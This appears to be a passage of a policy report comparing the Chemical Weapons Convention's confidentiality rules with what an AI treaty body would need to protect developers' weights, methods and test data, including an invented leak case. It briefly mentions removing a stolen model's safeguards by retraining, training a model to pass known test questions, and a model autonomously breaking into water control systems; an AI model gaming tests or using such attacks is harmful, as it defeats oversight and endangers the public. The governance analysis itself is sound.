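These figures count breaches rather than allegations, so they do not show how often a government complained or how often the Director-General closed a complaint after a preliminary review. They also exclude failed attacks. In 2023, the OPCW detected more than 3,600 attempts to hack its accounts and more than 4,500 phishing e-mails. In December 2021, intruders got into the secure area of its headquarters and slightly injured a security officer. The OPCW said member states' confidential information "remained protected".

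Two incidents from 2018 are better documented. Both involved Russia, and both were serious enough to test whether anyone would turn to the Commission.

### The Salisbury laboratory report

After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, a designated laboratory at Spiez in Switzerland analysed samples for the OPCW. According to al-bab's *Questions of Confidentiality*, Russia secretly obtained a copy of the laboratory's report, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, broke the confidentiality rules by quoting it at a news conference. Lavrov said the laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating chemical. The OPCW explained that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample it had prepared to check the laboratory's work.

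The Commission could have heard a dispute about this, because quoting a confidential report in public is an unauthorised disclosure. Several parties could have started one:

- The Director-General could have brought a claim against Russia, since the breach involved both the OPCW and a member state.
- Britain, where the samples came from, could have brought a claim against the OPCW if it thought the Secretariat or the laboratory had let the report out.
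- Britain and Russia could have agreed to go to the Commission together, which was hardly likely.
- The Conference, or the Executive Council on its behalf, could have referred a quarrel between the two governments without Russia's agreement.

None of them is known to have tried. People already knew that Lavrov had quoted the report, so a ruling confirming it would have added nothing. Finding out how Russia got the report would have been more useful, but neither the Commission nor the Director-General could have searched a Russian ministry, and Russia could have ignored any recommendation.

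The Secretariat also preferred to avoid public arguments. Al-bab reports that Arias told the Executive Council, apparently with this affair in mind, that public discussions with member states were not in the organisation's interest. He made an exception a year later, when Russia asked for its criticism of the Douma report to become an official document. This meant the OPCW had to publish the criticism, and it then published a detailed reply.

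### The attempt to hack the OPCW

In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wifi and expelled four of them. This would have been a much weaker case for the Commission. If the officers obtained nothing, there was no disclosure, so there was no breach. The attempt did not clearly violate the handling rules either, because the officers had not yet obtained any confidential information.

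The Director-General would therefore have struggled to bring an ordinary claim. The Conference or the Executive Council could still have referred the matter as another kind of confidentiality dispute, and the Netherlands could have asked them to. Both bodies can decide by a two-thirds majority, so Russia alone could not have blocked a referral. The Netherlands and Russia could also have agreed to take the matter to the Commission.

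But the Netherlands had little to gain. Its security services had already identified the officers and seized their equipment, and the government could expel them immediately. The Commission would have needed months to reach a conclusion the government could announce by itself. If the hackers had succeeded, the Commission could have helped by estimating the damage to the states whose files they took, though it still could not have made Russia pay.

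### Were there leaks worth a dispute?

The simplest explanation for the Commission's lack of cases is that few leaks do much harm. The published figures mostly support this. Most of the breaches in 2023 could never have become disputes, because they were governments sending their own declarations by insecure routes, and only two breaches in three years were serious. Short descriptions of those two would be the best test of the explanation. If both involved the Secretariat's internal papers, for example, no government would have had a reason to bring a case. But the explanation does not account for the Spiez report or the Douma leak, which the OPCW treated as serious.

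Owners may also fail to notice leaks. A chemical company might see only that a competitor's costs have fallen, and credit the competitor's engineers. The OPCW's figures cannot show how often this happens because they include only detected leaks. Evidence would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a trade secrets trial in which the files a company had to hand over included an inspector's notes. The Secretariat could also give each recipient of a document a slightly different copy and watch for the differences to appear elsewhere. That would help to trace documents, but not process settings that an inspector had memorised.

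Another possibility is that the Director-General settles most complaints before they reach the Commission. The rules encourage this by putting the Director-General's investigation and consultations first. An apology and a change in procedure may be all a government wants, especially if its losses were small. To show that settlement explains the lack of cases, the OPCW would need to publish how many complaints ended with the complaining government's agreement, because a government that simply gave up would also have brought no dispute to the Commission.

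### Would a claim have helped?

Other explanations assume that harmful leaks do occur, but that the victims can't use the Commission or don't think it is worth the trouble.

Companies cannot file claims with the Commission themselves, so some cases may end when a government declines to pursue them. Letters showing such refusals would be direct evidence, but they would be in national files. The United States is a useful comparison because American companies can sue their own government over a leak by OPCW staff. If they have sued several times, companies' lack of access to the Commission probably matters a great deal. If none has ever sued, the more likely reasons are that leaks are rare, hard to notice or hard to prove.

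The results, usually only recommendations, may also be too weak to justify the effort. OPCW staff do take employment disputes to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which can award them money, as it did Whelan, and this suggests that the strength of the remedy matters. The comparison is rough, because a dismissed employee has a much stronger personal reason to sue than a government does. A better test would be to make the Commission's awards binding and see whether any government brought a dispute, but member states are unlikely to agree to this because they might have to pay the awards.

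Governments may also worry about the political consequences of accusing an ally or the OPCW. The same worry may help explain why there has never been a challenge inspection. Records of a ministry dropping a strong claim to preserve good relations would support this explanation. It is not convincing for the 2018 incidents, though, because Britain had already accused Russia of the poisoning and the Netherlands publicly accused it of the hacking attempt. A confidentiality complaint would have done little extra damage, so weak remedies explain their choices better.

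Finally, a claim could spread the secret further. The government has to describe the breach and justify its estimate of the damage, which may require details that the original leak did not include. The other side sees this material, and so may Commission members from rival countries. The current members include citizens of Russia, China, Iran and Britain, all serving in a personal capacity. A dispute can lead to further disclosure even without a case. In the Spiez affair, the OPCW could only correct Lavrov's account by revealing something about its control samples.

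One country that destroyed its chemical weapons asked the OPCW to treat its name as Highly Protected, so the OPCW's annual reports call it "a State Party". Al-bab identifies it as South Korea. A government that wants its name withheld even after others have published it would presumably hesitate to explain a military secret to a panel of foreigners.

The Commission has safeguards, including secrecy obligations and a classified annex for sensitive findings. If fear of disclosure is the main obstacle, governments should be more willing to use a procedure in which only two or three people see the evidence. They should also be more willing to bring claims against the OPCW, which already has the information, than against another government. There are no known cases of either kind to compare.

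### A backstop or an unwanted remedy

A defender of the Commission could argue that it works without hearing cases. The Director-General knows that a dissatisfied government can demand an outside review, so the Secretariat has a reason to protect information well and investigate complaints properly. On this view, the Commission's main achievement is that governments settle disputes before they reach it. It is also cheap to run, since it ordinarily holds one short meeting a year.

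For this to be true, someone has to worry about the possibility of a case. An official finding of carelessness could make governments trust the OPCW less, which is a real threat to an organisation that depends on cooperation. The threat is much weaker for a government that leaks on purpose. The Commission evidently did not deter Lavrov from quoting the Spiez report in front of journalists.

The less flattering view is that governments keep the Commission because abolishing it would be awkward, and use other methods when they have a serious complaint. The 2018 incidents fit this view better. The Netherlands expelled the hackers, the OPCW corrected Lavrov's account, and nobody seems to have thought the Commission could add anything. But two incidents involving Russian intelligence are a poor guide to how governments would respond to an ordinary commercial leak, where nobody can be expelled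 and the company mainly wants compensation. The Commission might suit such a case reasonably well if the OPCW agreed to arbitrate.

The available evidence does not show which of these explanations is correct. A year with no cases could mean that inspectors kept every secret, that a company never noticed its loss, or that a ministry decided a complaint was not worth making. The OPCW could narrow this down without revealing anything sensitive by publishing the Commission's reports since 1998, along with yearly figures for how many breaches member states alleged, how many of those allegations the Director-General upheld, and how many the complaining government considered settled. If governments often remained dissatisfied and still did not go to the Commission, it would be hard to keep calling the Commission a successful deterrent.

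## What data an AI treaty body would hold and how it is protected now

No international body inspects AI developers yet, so nobody has had to write rules as detailed as the OPCW's to protect their secrets. But researchers have published several plans for verifying an AI treaty that describe what inspectors would need to see. Some governments have also started to collect the same kinds of data for their own purposes.

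### The data and who would want it

How much data a treaty body would hold depends on what the treaty limits. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a cap on owning AI chips requires only a declaration of the chips and a search for hidden ones. Rules about the models themselves require much more, because someone has to test them. Under a broad agreement, developers would declare their model weights, training code, training data and users' data. A body that regulated dangerous capabilities would probably also want security plans and incident reports.

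| Data | Who would gain from a leak | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Records of chips owned, with locations | A state choosing targets; competitors estimating a company's capacity | Military, some commercial |
| Records of what the chips are running | Competitors who want to know what is coming next | Commercial |
| Training code and methods | Competitors and states with weaker models | Commercial and military |
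| Training data and users' prompts | Competitors, criminals and spies | Commercial; loss of privacy; military if the data includes government secrets |
| Unreleased test results | Competitors; attackers looking for a model that can help them | Commercial and public danger |
| Security plans | Anyone trying to steal the rest of this list | Depends on what they steal |
| Incident reports | People who want to repeat the attack or failure; competitors | Public danger until someone fixes the flaw; commercial |
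| Model weights | Anyone with enough chips to run the model | Commercial, military and public danger |

Chip locations may be among the easier secrets to share. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could use them to pick targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Records of how developers use the chips are more sensitive, because under this plan they would include model weights and algorithms.

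Training methods are hard to protect for a different reason. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge. An inspector might remember one after a short look at the code, much as the Monsanto engineer remembered what was on display at Luling. A leaked method could also weaken the treaty. Suppose the treaty bans training runs above a certain amount of computation, and a new method halves the computation a model needs. Anyone with the method could then train a model that used to need twice the limit without exceeding it.

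Besides holding test results, the treaty body would have to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that saw them in advance could train its model to pass the tests.

Model weights are the most damaging data to lose, because a thief can run a stolen copy without the owner's help and remove its safeguards with further training, and the owner cannot recall it. Scher thinks company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state, so the weights may already not be very safe. Keeping a copy at the treaty body would still add a second place from which they could be stolen.

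### The draft agreement on superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty article by article. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people until it is safe. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Sixteen high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, can reach the lower threshold in a week. A Coalition Technical Body would do roughly the job of the OPCW's Secretariat, supervised by a council that would initially include only the United States and China.

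They acknowledge that their plan "risks leaking sensitive information". The provisions on secrecy are spread over several articles.

| Subject | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training code and data (Article IV) | Staff get "supervised access to all data, with access logging appropriate to the data's sensitivity" | Who decides how sensitive the data is |
| Inspectors at training sites (Article IV) | They "may not remove electronic storage devices or data from the training facility" | What they remember |
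| The Technical Body's own security (Article IV) | It "will maintain robust security practices" | What counts as robust |
| Reports on research (Article IX) | They keep "as much sensitive information confidential as possible" | Who decides what is possible |
| Reports from governments and whistleblowers (Article X) | The division that receives them "takes precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security, and state secrets" | Which precautions |
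| Challenge inspections (Article X) | Inspectors take "absolute care" and pass on only what is pertinent | Who settles a dispute over what is pertinent |
| Tests of models (Article XIII) | "Parties will not gain access to AI models they did not train", unless the owner agrees | Whether code and methods get the same protection |

The ban on removing data is the firmest of these, but another clause of Article IV weakens it. On request, a state must give the Technical Body the finished model and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. The body can test models at its own facilities, so some copies could leave the developer's site. The draft leaves the details to an annex that does not exist yet.

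A bigger problem is that the Technical Body must give the United States and China everything it receives or produces. Under Article X, it "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC". An American company planning a medium-sized training run would have to report all its training code and data, which the Chinese government could then see. The U.S. government could likewise see what a Chinese company reported. Article XIII probably keeps the model itself out of this exchange, but the draft has no rule for which article prevails.

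Scher and colleagues expect, probably rightly, that both powers will insist on checking compliance for themselves. The draft would also make the exchange less damaging than it would be today. Training runs large enough to need approval could use only techniques from an approved list, so their code should contain few new secrets. But a company might have to reveal an older secret to get it onto the list, and its training data would be just as sensitive as before. That data could include medical records, bank details or classified material.

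Confidential data could also leak through whistleblowers. Employees could report suspected violations to the Technical Body or to any member government, and a non-disclosure agreement could not stop them. This would help catch violations, but an engineer who sincerely suspected one might give secret code to a rival government as evidence. The draft expressly makes it a violation to expose a whistleblower's identity without authorisation, but no clause does the same for leaking code or weights.

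The Director-General could also publish detailed test information if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The draft doesn't require the Director-General to get the developer's consent or warn the developer first.

A developer would have no remedy after a leak. Only a government could complain, and the government it accused would have five days to explain. If the council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, take away AI hardware or call for sanctions, but the draft does not mention compensation. The council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

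Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for challenge inspections, dispute settlement and withdrawal. For secrecy, they cite the IAEA's standard agreement with states, which requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect industrial secrets. The Convention contains the same phrase, but they do not discuss the Confidentiality Annex, which puts it into practice. They also suggest borrowing intelligence agencies' rule that nobody passes on shared information without permission from the agency that supplied it, though this would be hard to combine with Article X.

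Their appendix describes a more modest early stage, in which the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the locations of data centres, but not weights or algorithms. Each side would learn much less about whether the other was cheating, but a leak would also do much less harm.

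### Checking data without seeing it

Baker and colleagues take a more technical approach. They would have developers declare their weights, data and code in a form that inspectors could test but not read. One way to do this is Confidential Computing, a security feature of some chips. It would work like this:

1. The developer encrypts its model and the inspectors encrypt their tests.
2. Each side gives access to one agreed program on specified hardware, after examining the program's code.
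3. The hardware runs the program and stops either side from reading the other's data.
4. The program produces a result, such as a pass or a fail, with a digital signature showing that it came from the agreed program.

Another option is a small group of computers that both sides guard and whose security both can check. The computers could take in a lot of information but would release very little.

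The size of the output matters because a dishonest inspector could design tests to extract secrets. A pass-or-fail result carries one bit of information. At that rate, copying a terabyte of weights would take 8 trillion tests, so the weights would be safe, but a training method that fits in one kilobyte would take only 8,000. Baker and colleagues warn that even kilobytes of output could leak an algorithm.

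The technology is not ready for this use. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break existing versions of Confidential Computing, and a government might not trust chips designed by a rival's companies. Also, if a test suggested a violation without proving it, inspectors might eventually have to read the code themselves, and a developer under suspicion would then lose the protection.

Some checks also require a developer to keep training data or users' prompts in case inspectors need them later. A hospital or an intelligence agency might object to the developer keeping its prompts at all. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk, including:

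- deleting the data after a short period, perhaps days;
- letting large customers store their own data and submit it on request;
- keeping only a small random sample;
- storing it under encryption in the customer's own country.

Scher's 2026 paper covers 28 ways to verify limits on AI research. Some are very intrusive, such as resident auditors, monitoring software on researchers' computers and inspectors' access to meeting notes. Scher suggests that an AI system could read code instead of a person and report only apparent violations. The paper names "security leakage" as a major risk but leaves the safeguards to future work. It cites the Chemical Weapons Convention for interviews, inspections and record-keeping, but not for confidentiality.

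*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes the same selective use of the OPCW. It models the monitoring of AI chips on the organisation's inspections, declarations and sampling, and proposes linking cloud providers' usage logs to customers' identities. Its description of OPCW verification leaves out the confidentiality rules, although the linked logs would show how much computing power each customer used.

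*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends the simpler precaution of building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors could watch the AI chips closely without seeing unrelated secrets. This would help more with new buildings than with existing ones.

These precautions are meant to prevent leaks. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave open which organisation would do the verifying, so they also propose no rules on who would investigate a leak or pay for the damage.

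### Binding rules in the European Union

Article 78 of the EU AI Act legally binds the European Commission, national regulators, the bodies that certify AI systems and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, and may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work. They must also keep the data secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

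Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives source code extra protection. A regulator can see the code of a high-risk AI system only if it needs the code to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after it has exhausted the other tests and documents or found them insufficient.

An authority must consult the authority that gave it information in confidence before disclosing that information, but it does not always need the other authority's consent. The Commission and member countries can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate protection. The clause does not mention international organisations, so an AI treaty would probably need its own rule allowing them to pass data to the treaty body.

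Article 78 of the EU AI Act gives stronger protection to police, immigration and asylum authorities that develop their own high-risk systems. Their technical documents stay on their premises, and only regulators with the right security clearance may see them, though regulators can still demand a copy. The article does not give private developers the same right to keep documents on their own premises.

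Some critics think the EU AI Act already protects companies too much. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that a company can often obstruct a regulator just by asserting that something is a trade secret, while the regulator has to show that disclosure is strictly necessary. The regulator can respond that Article 78 lists the effective implementation of the Act among the interests that confidentiality should protect, but how well that argument works will depend on the courts.

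Article 78 contains no right to compensation. A developer whose code leaked from a regulator would have to find a remedy elsewhere in EU or national law.

### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

The British and American governments get much of their access to unreleased models through agreements with developers. Britain's AI Security Institute has also tried a technical approach, running confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools. According to Baker and colleagues, this pilot used some existing confidential computing systems, so it is stronger evidence that such tests are practical than it is that they could resist a determined spy agency.

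In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing unit in the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The confidentiality terms do not appear to be public. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials later told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order. The pause makes it less likely that a report will reveal something a developer wanted to keep private, but it does not protect the results from theft, and the public learns less about the models.

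That order, from June 2026, called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, whose developers publish the weights anyway.

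Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about how voluntary the framework is. Just Security pointed out that the order creates no mandatory licence and cites no law that would allow one. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. One early case supports the second view. In June the government asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model at first only to partners that officials had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A developer worried about leaks could legally refuse to take part, but might be afraid to.

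It would also struggle to judge the risk. Semafor reported that the White House briefed a handful of companies in August and told them it would not publish the framework, though officials still planned a public event to promote it. Some in the industry feared that other companies would stay out because they knew too little about the framework. Without the text, outsiders can't check who in the government may see a model, how long officials keep the results, or whether they may share them with allies.

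There is also no public sign that the framework or the testing agreements compensate a developer after a leak. The law that lets American chemical companies sue over leaks by OPCW staff covers only inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI company could still argue that the government had taken its property by disclosing a trade secret, but its chances would probably depend on what officials had promised about confidentiality when they received the model.

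## Applying the chemical weapons rules to AI developer data

Suppose 60 countries have joined a treaty that lists controlled AI capabilities. A model with a listed capability must pass security checks before its developer can release it. The body that maintains the list has copied the Annex and the Policy almost word for word. Six companies in three of the member states build the most advanced models.

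One of the six companies tests an unreleased model on 40 simulated control systems for water supplies. The model breaks into 31 of them without human help, while the company's previous model broke into two. The company asks its government to propose adding this capability to the list. It is worried about the danger, but it also knows a listing would slow its five rivals. Other governments therefore have good reason to check the results before they vote.

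### What leaves the company

The company's file has five parts, and the treaty body does not need to take all of them away.

| Part of the file | Why the treaty body might want it | When it stops being sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| The score, 31 out of 40 | To show that the capability exists | When a rival announces something similar, perhaps within a year |
| The simulated systems | To judge whether the test was realistic | When developers stop using the test |
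| Transcripts of the 31 break-ins | To confirm that the model worked unaided | When water companies have fixed the flaws, perhaps in ten years |
| The training method behind the improvement | To judge how soon other developers could do the same | When rivals discover it |
| The model weights | To repeat the test | Commercially, when better models come out; as a danger, when the attacks no longer work |

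The OPCW Annex's rule of minimum collection works well for AI developer data. Two inspectors visit the company, choose ten of the 40 systems at random and watch the company repeat those tests. If the company had invented ten of its 31 successes, the inspectors would have about a 96 percent chance of picking at least one of them. A failed repeat would justify more testing, but it would not prove fraud, because a model can behave differently each time.

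The inspectors leave with ten results and a note that nobody helped the model. Everything else stays on a locked computer at the company. Inspectors can protect the transcripts with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the whole transcript file, in place of the joint seal they would put on a container. If the company later changes one word of a transcript, the hash will no longer match. The treaty body can keep the hash at its own office because nobody can reconstruct the transcripts from it.

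However, the Annex mentions on-site storage for documents "required only for the inspection of a specific facility". These transcripts are also evidence for a vote, so a government that wanted copies could argue that the rule doesn't cover them. An AI treaty should let the owner keep such files on site, whatever the treaty body needs them for.

The minimum information inspectors need is also harder to determine for an AI developer than for a chemical plant. At a plant, inspectors can check whether the amounts of chemicals add up. With an AI developer, a government might accept the score from the company's simulations but suspect that the company made them too easy, and somebody would then have to examine the simulations as well.

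### Which level, and for how long

The government sends the treaty body a 12-page report containing the score, three of the transcripts and a paragraph on the training method. It includes the method to show that other developers could soon have the same capability.

The OPCW Policy's examples classify especially sensitive material like this as Highly Protected, which is also the default for any unmarked sensitive information that inspectors see. That high default suits AI data because an inspector might not realise that one line of code took the company a year to discover.

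The company has no say in the classification level. Its government wants votes, so it might prefer a lower level that makes the report easier for foreign officials to handle. In this case the government chooses Highly Protected, but the company has to rely on the government's goodwill for that.

The criteria for that level fit the transcripts badly. They cover harm to the treaty or to particular states, companies and people, but the transcripts are dangerous mainly because anyone could use them against any town with the same equipment. Officials could probably fit this danger under the existing wording, but an AI treaty's criteria should explicitly include danger to the public.

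Classification with no end date is a bigger problem for AI developer data than for chemical data. Suppose a report of a model's test scores is classified as Highly Protected, and a year later two rivals have announced similar scores. Staff still have to number every copy of the report. If this happens to hundreds of reports, most of the treaty body's top-level files will soon contain outdated information, though the transcripts may be as dangerous as ever.

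The whole report should therefore not have a single expiry date. The score could lose its classification after 18 months unless the government renewed it, while the transcripts would stay classified until a technical review found that the attacks no longer worked. Even after the score's classification lapsed, publishing it would need separate approval. Governments would have extra work because they would have to track two dates for one document.

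### Sixty governments want the evidence

The OPCW decides how to classify information separately from who may see it, which is useful for AI developer data. The score and the training method can both be Highly Protected even if all 60 governments need the score and none needs the method.

Every OPCW member automatically receives declarations, but evidence for a listing is different because nobody has accused the company of a violation. Unless the AI treaty promised this evidence to every member, each government would need the Director-General's approval and the agreement of the government that supplied the report to see it.

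That government could refuse to share the whole report, but a listing requires 40 of the 60 votes, so the proposal fails if 21 governments won't vote for a rule whose evidence they haven't seen. The government therefore agrees to share it, and 48 governments collect a copy. The proposal passes by 44 votes to nine, with seven abstentions. If five officials read each copy, 240 people outside the treaty body have now seen three working attacks and a description of the training method.

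The treaty body could have shown the transcripts on a screen in a closed meeting instead. This would have reduced copying, but most delegates are diplomats and could not judge a transcript without an expert beside them.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers a faster route. Its Director-General could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council, at first just the United States and China, approved it. Far fewer people would need to see the evidence before the rule took effect. But members outside the council would have to obey a rule based on evidence they might never see, and some countries would probably refuse to join for that reason. The draft also gives every member a representative in the division that defines restricted research, so the evidence could still spread widely.

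Coded names would not protect the company's identity. Even if the treaty body called it "Developer 4", everyone would know which government had made the proposal. If that country had two leading developers, a reader would have an even chance of guessing the right one without reading the report, and the training method described in it would probably identify the company.

### Experts from rival companies

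The treaty body needs people who can tell a real break-in from a staged one, and most people with that skill work for AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred of them are critical to the most advanced work. They quote the head of an Amazon research lab, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing power to develop a leading model.

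If the treaty body hired an engineer on 18 months' leave from one of the five rival companies, the company's government would get 30 days' notice under the OPCW's rules but no veto.

The Policy requires members of the Confidentiality Commission to withdraw from disputes in which they have a conflict of interest. This rule would not work if applied strictly to analysts, because there are only six leading AI companies. An engineer employed by one of them would have a conflict with all six, since the other five are competitors, and could not work on any company's file.

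The treaty body could hire academics and staff from government testing institutes instead, though some of them will also want jobs in the industry. It could also pay departing experts not to work for AI companies for a year. Paying $500,000 each to ten departing experts a year would cost $5 million. That seems reasonable for people who have read the secrets of several companies, and a year is long enough for many of those secrets to lose value.

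The five-year secrecy agreement therefore suits AI training methods better than chemical processes, which may stay valuable for decades. Five years is still too short for information that stays dangerous for longer, such as instructions for attacking equipment that water companies replace every 20 years.

### The leak

Two months after the vote, somebody posts photographs of the three transcripts online, with the copy number cropped out. Nine days later, criminals use one of the transcripts to cut off the water for two days in a town in a member state with no AI industry. Soon afterwards, the rival that the engineer has just gone back to work for releases a model that appears to use the same training method.

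The treaty body's log lists the 12 staff members who opened the report, including the engineer, and the 48 governments that collected it, but not the officials who read it afterwards. The rival says its researchers found the method themselves, which is plausible because all six companies work on similar problems. The company could also have learned the method from its own government.

The Director-General opens an investigation, but the Policy sets no deadline for warning the people a leak endangers. Scher and colleagues allow governments five days to answer a concern about compliance, half the Convention's limit, because digital developments spread quickly. Even five days would be too long if a working attack had leaked. An AI treaty should require the treaty body to warn every member state within 24 hours, even if it does not yet know who was responsible. The warning might lead a few more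 criminals to look for the transcripts, but the water companies would have had eight days to protect themselves.

The leak would have been worse if the treaty body had stored the weights. A thief could copy a terabyte of weights in a little over two hours over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second office connection. A regular audit of the access log might reveal the theft weeks later, but by then nobody would know how many copies existed.

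### The claim

The company had expected to be the only one using the method for eight months and to earn an extra $5 million a month from it, so it estimates its loss at $40 million. The town spent $3 million on repairs and emergency water.

Neither the company nor the town can file a claim. The company's government can take the case to the treaty body's Confidentiality Commission, but that government has just won the vote and may not want to embarrass the organisation that will enforce the listing. The town's government would have to argue that the breach involved it, even though the leaked information was never its own.

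If both governments go ahead and the Commission accepts their figures, the outcome depends on who leaked the report. If a staff member leaked it, the copied exemption from liability means the treaty body owes nothing. If an official of a member state leaked it, the exemption does not protect that state, but the state can ignore the Commission's recommendation.

A $40 million payment would roughly compensate a company for a lost commercial advantage, but the transcripts would stay online, and every other town with the same equipment would still be at risk. For dangerous information, money is most useful if it quickly pays for repairs.

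### How the IAEA's rules differ

The IAEA deals with some of these problems differently. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets out the agency's standard terms.

| Question | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Can sensitive documents stay in the inspected country? | Yes, at the site, if inspectors need them only for that site | Yes, for design information, if the state asks and keeps it available for further checks |
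| Which governments see the details? | All members receive declarations; other details need separate approval | Only those on the IAEA's Board of Governors, and only as far as the agency's work requires |
| Can a state refuse an inspector? | Yes | Yes, at any time, but repeated refusals can go to the Board |
| Who pays for damage caused by inspections? | The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff | The two sides settle claims under international law |
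| Can one side force binding arbitration? | No | Yes, for most disputes about the agreement |

The IAEA's rule on documents is better for an AI developer because the state's request is enough to keep them on site. In the invented case, the government could have required anyone who wanted to read the transcripts to do so at the company. The rule covers information about the design of nuclear facilities, so an AI treaty would have to extend it to models and test results.

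Another safeguards text, reprinted in IAEA (2026), lets staff disclose industrial secrets only to the Director General and to colleagues the Director General has authorised. If the AI treaty limited the report to a board of 12 governments with five readers each, 60 outsiders would see it instead of 240. But the three countries with leading AI companies would certainly want seats, so the training method would still reach the governments best able to exploit it, and might not reach those that only wanted to protect their water supplies.

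Other governments would also have to trust the board's conclusion, which is easier with nuclear material. Greco pointed out that the IAEA's accounting covered only plutonium, thorium and uranium, which are easier to detect because they are radioactive. Under the standard agreement, the agency reports how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. A government can understand these figures without seeing the plant. There is no comparable unit for how dangerous an AI model is, so governments have more reason to ask for the details.

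The biggest difference is in the remedies. If negotiation fails, either side can demand binding arbitration. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If one side names nobody within 30 days, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. In the hypothetical case, the company's government could force the treaty body to defend itself in arbitration.

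The government might still lose, because the agreement does not guarantee compensation and the government would have to show that the treaty body was responsible under international law. The company could not bring the case itself. The agreement would also not help against a second state that had leaked the report, because it is only between the first state and the treaty body.

### Changes to the OPCW's rules

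Working attack instructions and model weights should have their own classification level, above Highly Protected. Nobody could copy this material or remove it from the owner's premises, and inspectors would view it in pairs. The level should apply automatically, so that a government could not lower it to win votes. Scher and colleagues mention a precedent, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone, including a private company, produced it.

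They also note that nobody has settled whether the American rule is constitutional. An AI version could stop independent researchers from discussing flaws they found themselves. It should therefore cover only a short list of types of material that inspectors see under the treaty. Otherwise governments would use the strictest level for everything. The remaining drawback is that most governments would have to vote without reading the transcripts.

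**Rights for developers.** A company should be able to propose a classification level for its own data, because it knows better than any ministry which lines of a report a competitor would want. It should also be able to file a claim if its government does not. Six rich companies could use such claims to wear down the organisation that regulates them. The treaty could limit this risk by allowing claims only for money and only after a leak, so that no company could sue to delay a listing. Governments might still dislike company claims, which could expose their own mistakes.

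An outsider should investigate every serious leak of developer data. Otherwise, if an engineer at the treaty body were suspected of a leak, the Director-General would have to investigate whether his or her own decisions to hire the engineer and approve the engineer's access had led to it. Member states should choose and clear the investigator in advance, because finding someone acceptable to both the United States and China could take longer than the investigation. One more person would read the leaked file, but a finding that cleared the treaty body would be more credible.

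Governments should accept binding arbitration when they join an AI agreement, as in the IAEA's agreements, rather than after a leak. This could deter some countries from joining. A cap on what any state might have to pay would help, but it would leave the owner of a very valuable secret with part of the loss.

A compensation fund that pays up to $50 million per leak would need about $5 million a year if one serious leak is expected every ten years. If the six developers pay half, each contributes about $420,000 a year, and the 60 governments contribute an average of about $42,000. The fund could cover both the company's $40 million and the town's $3 million without anyone having to prove who leaked the report. It should pay for urgent repairs first.

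The fund has two problems. A stolen training method could be worth far more than the fund's $50 million limit, and developers would be paying for leaks they did not cause. Some of the money should therefore come from the treaty body's own budget, and that amount should rise with the quantity of sensitive data the body stores. This would give its managers a financial reason to leave data with the companies.

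Stricter handling and faster warnings should come before the changes to compensation because they could prevent some of the damage, while the fund and arbitration would only determine who pays for it.

### Testing the model without sharing the file

Governments asked for the transcripts because they did not trust the company's test, but they could have run their own. Baker and colleagues proposed doing this on hardware that hides each side's data from the other, and a more realistic trial has since taken place.

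Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tested one of Google's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. They used a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that encrypts everything in its memory. Google did not see the questions, the evaluators did not see the model's weights, and only overall results left the enclave. They put the extra computation at under 5 percent. They also ran a private set of prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute. The earlier British pilot with Anthropic had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data.

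Each side normally wants to read any program that will handle its data, but the code that runs a model can be a trade secret too. In the trial, Trask and colleagues therefore let each side redact parts of its program. The redacted parts may use only approved basic operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

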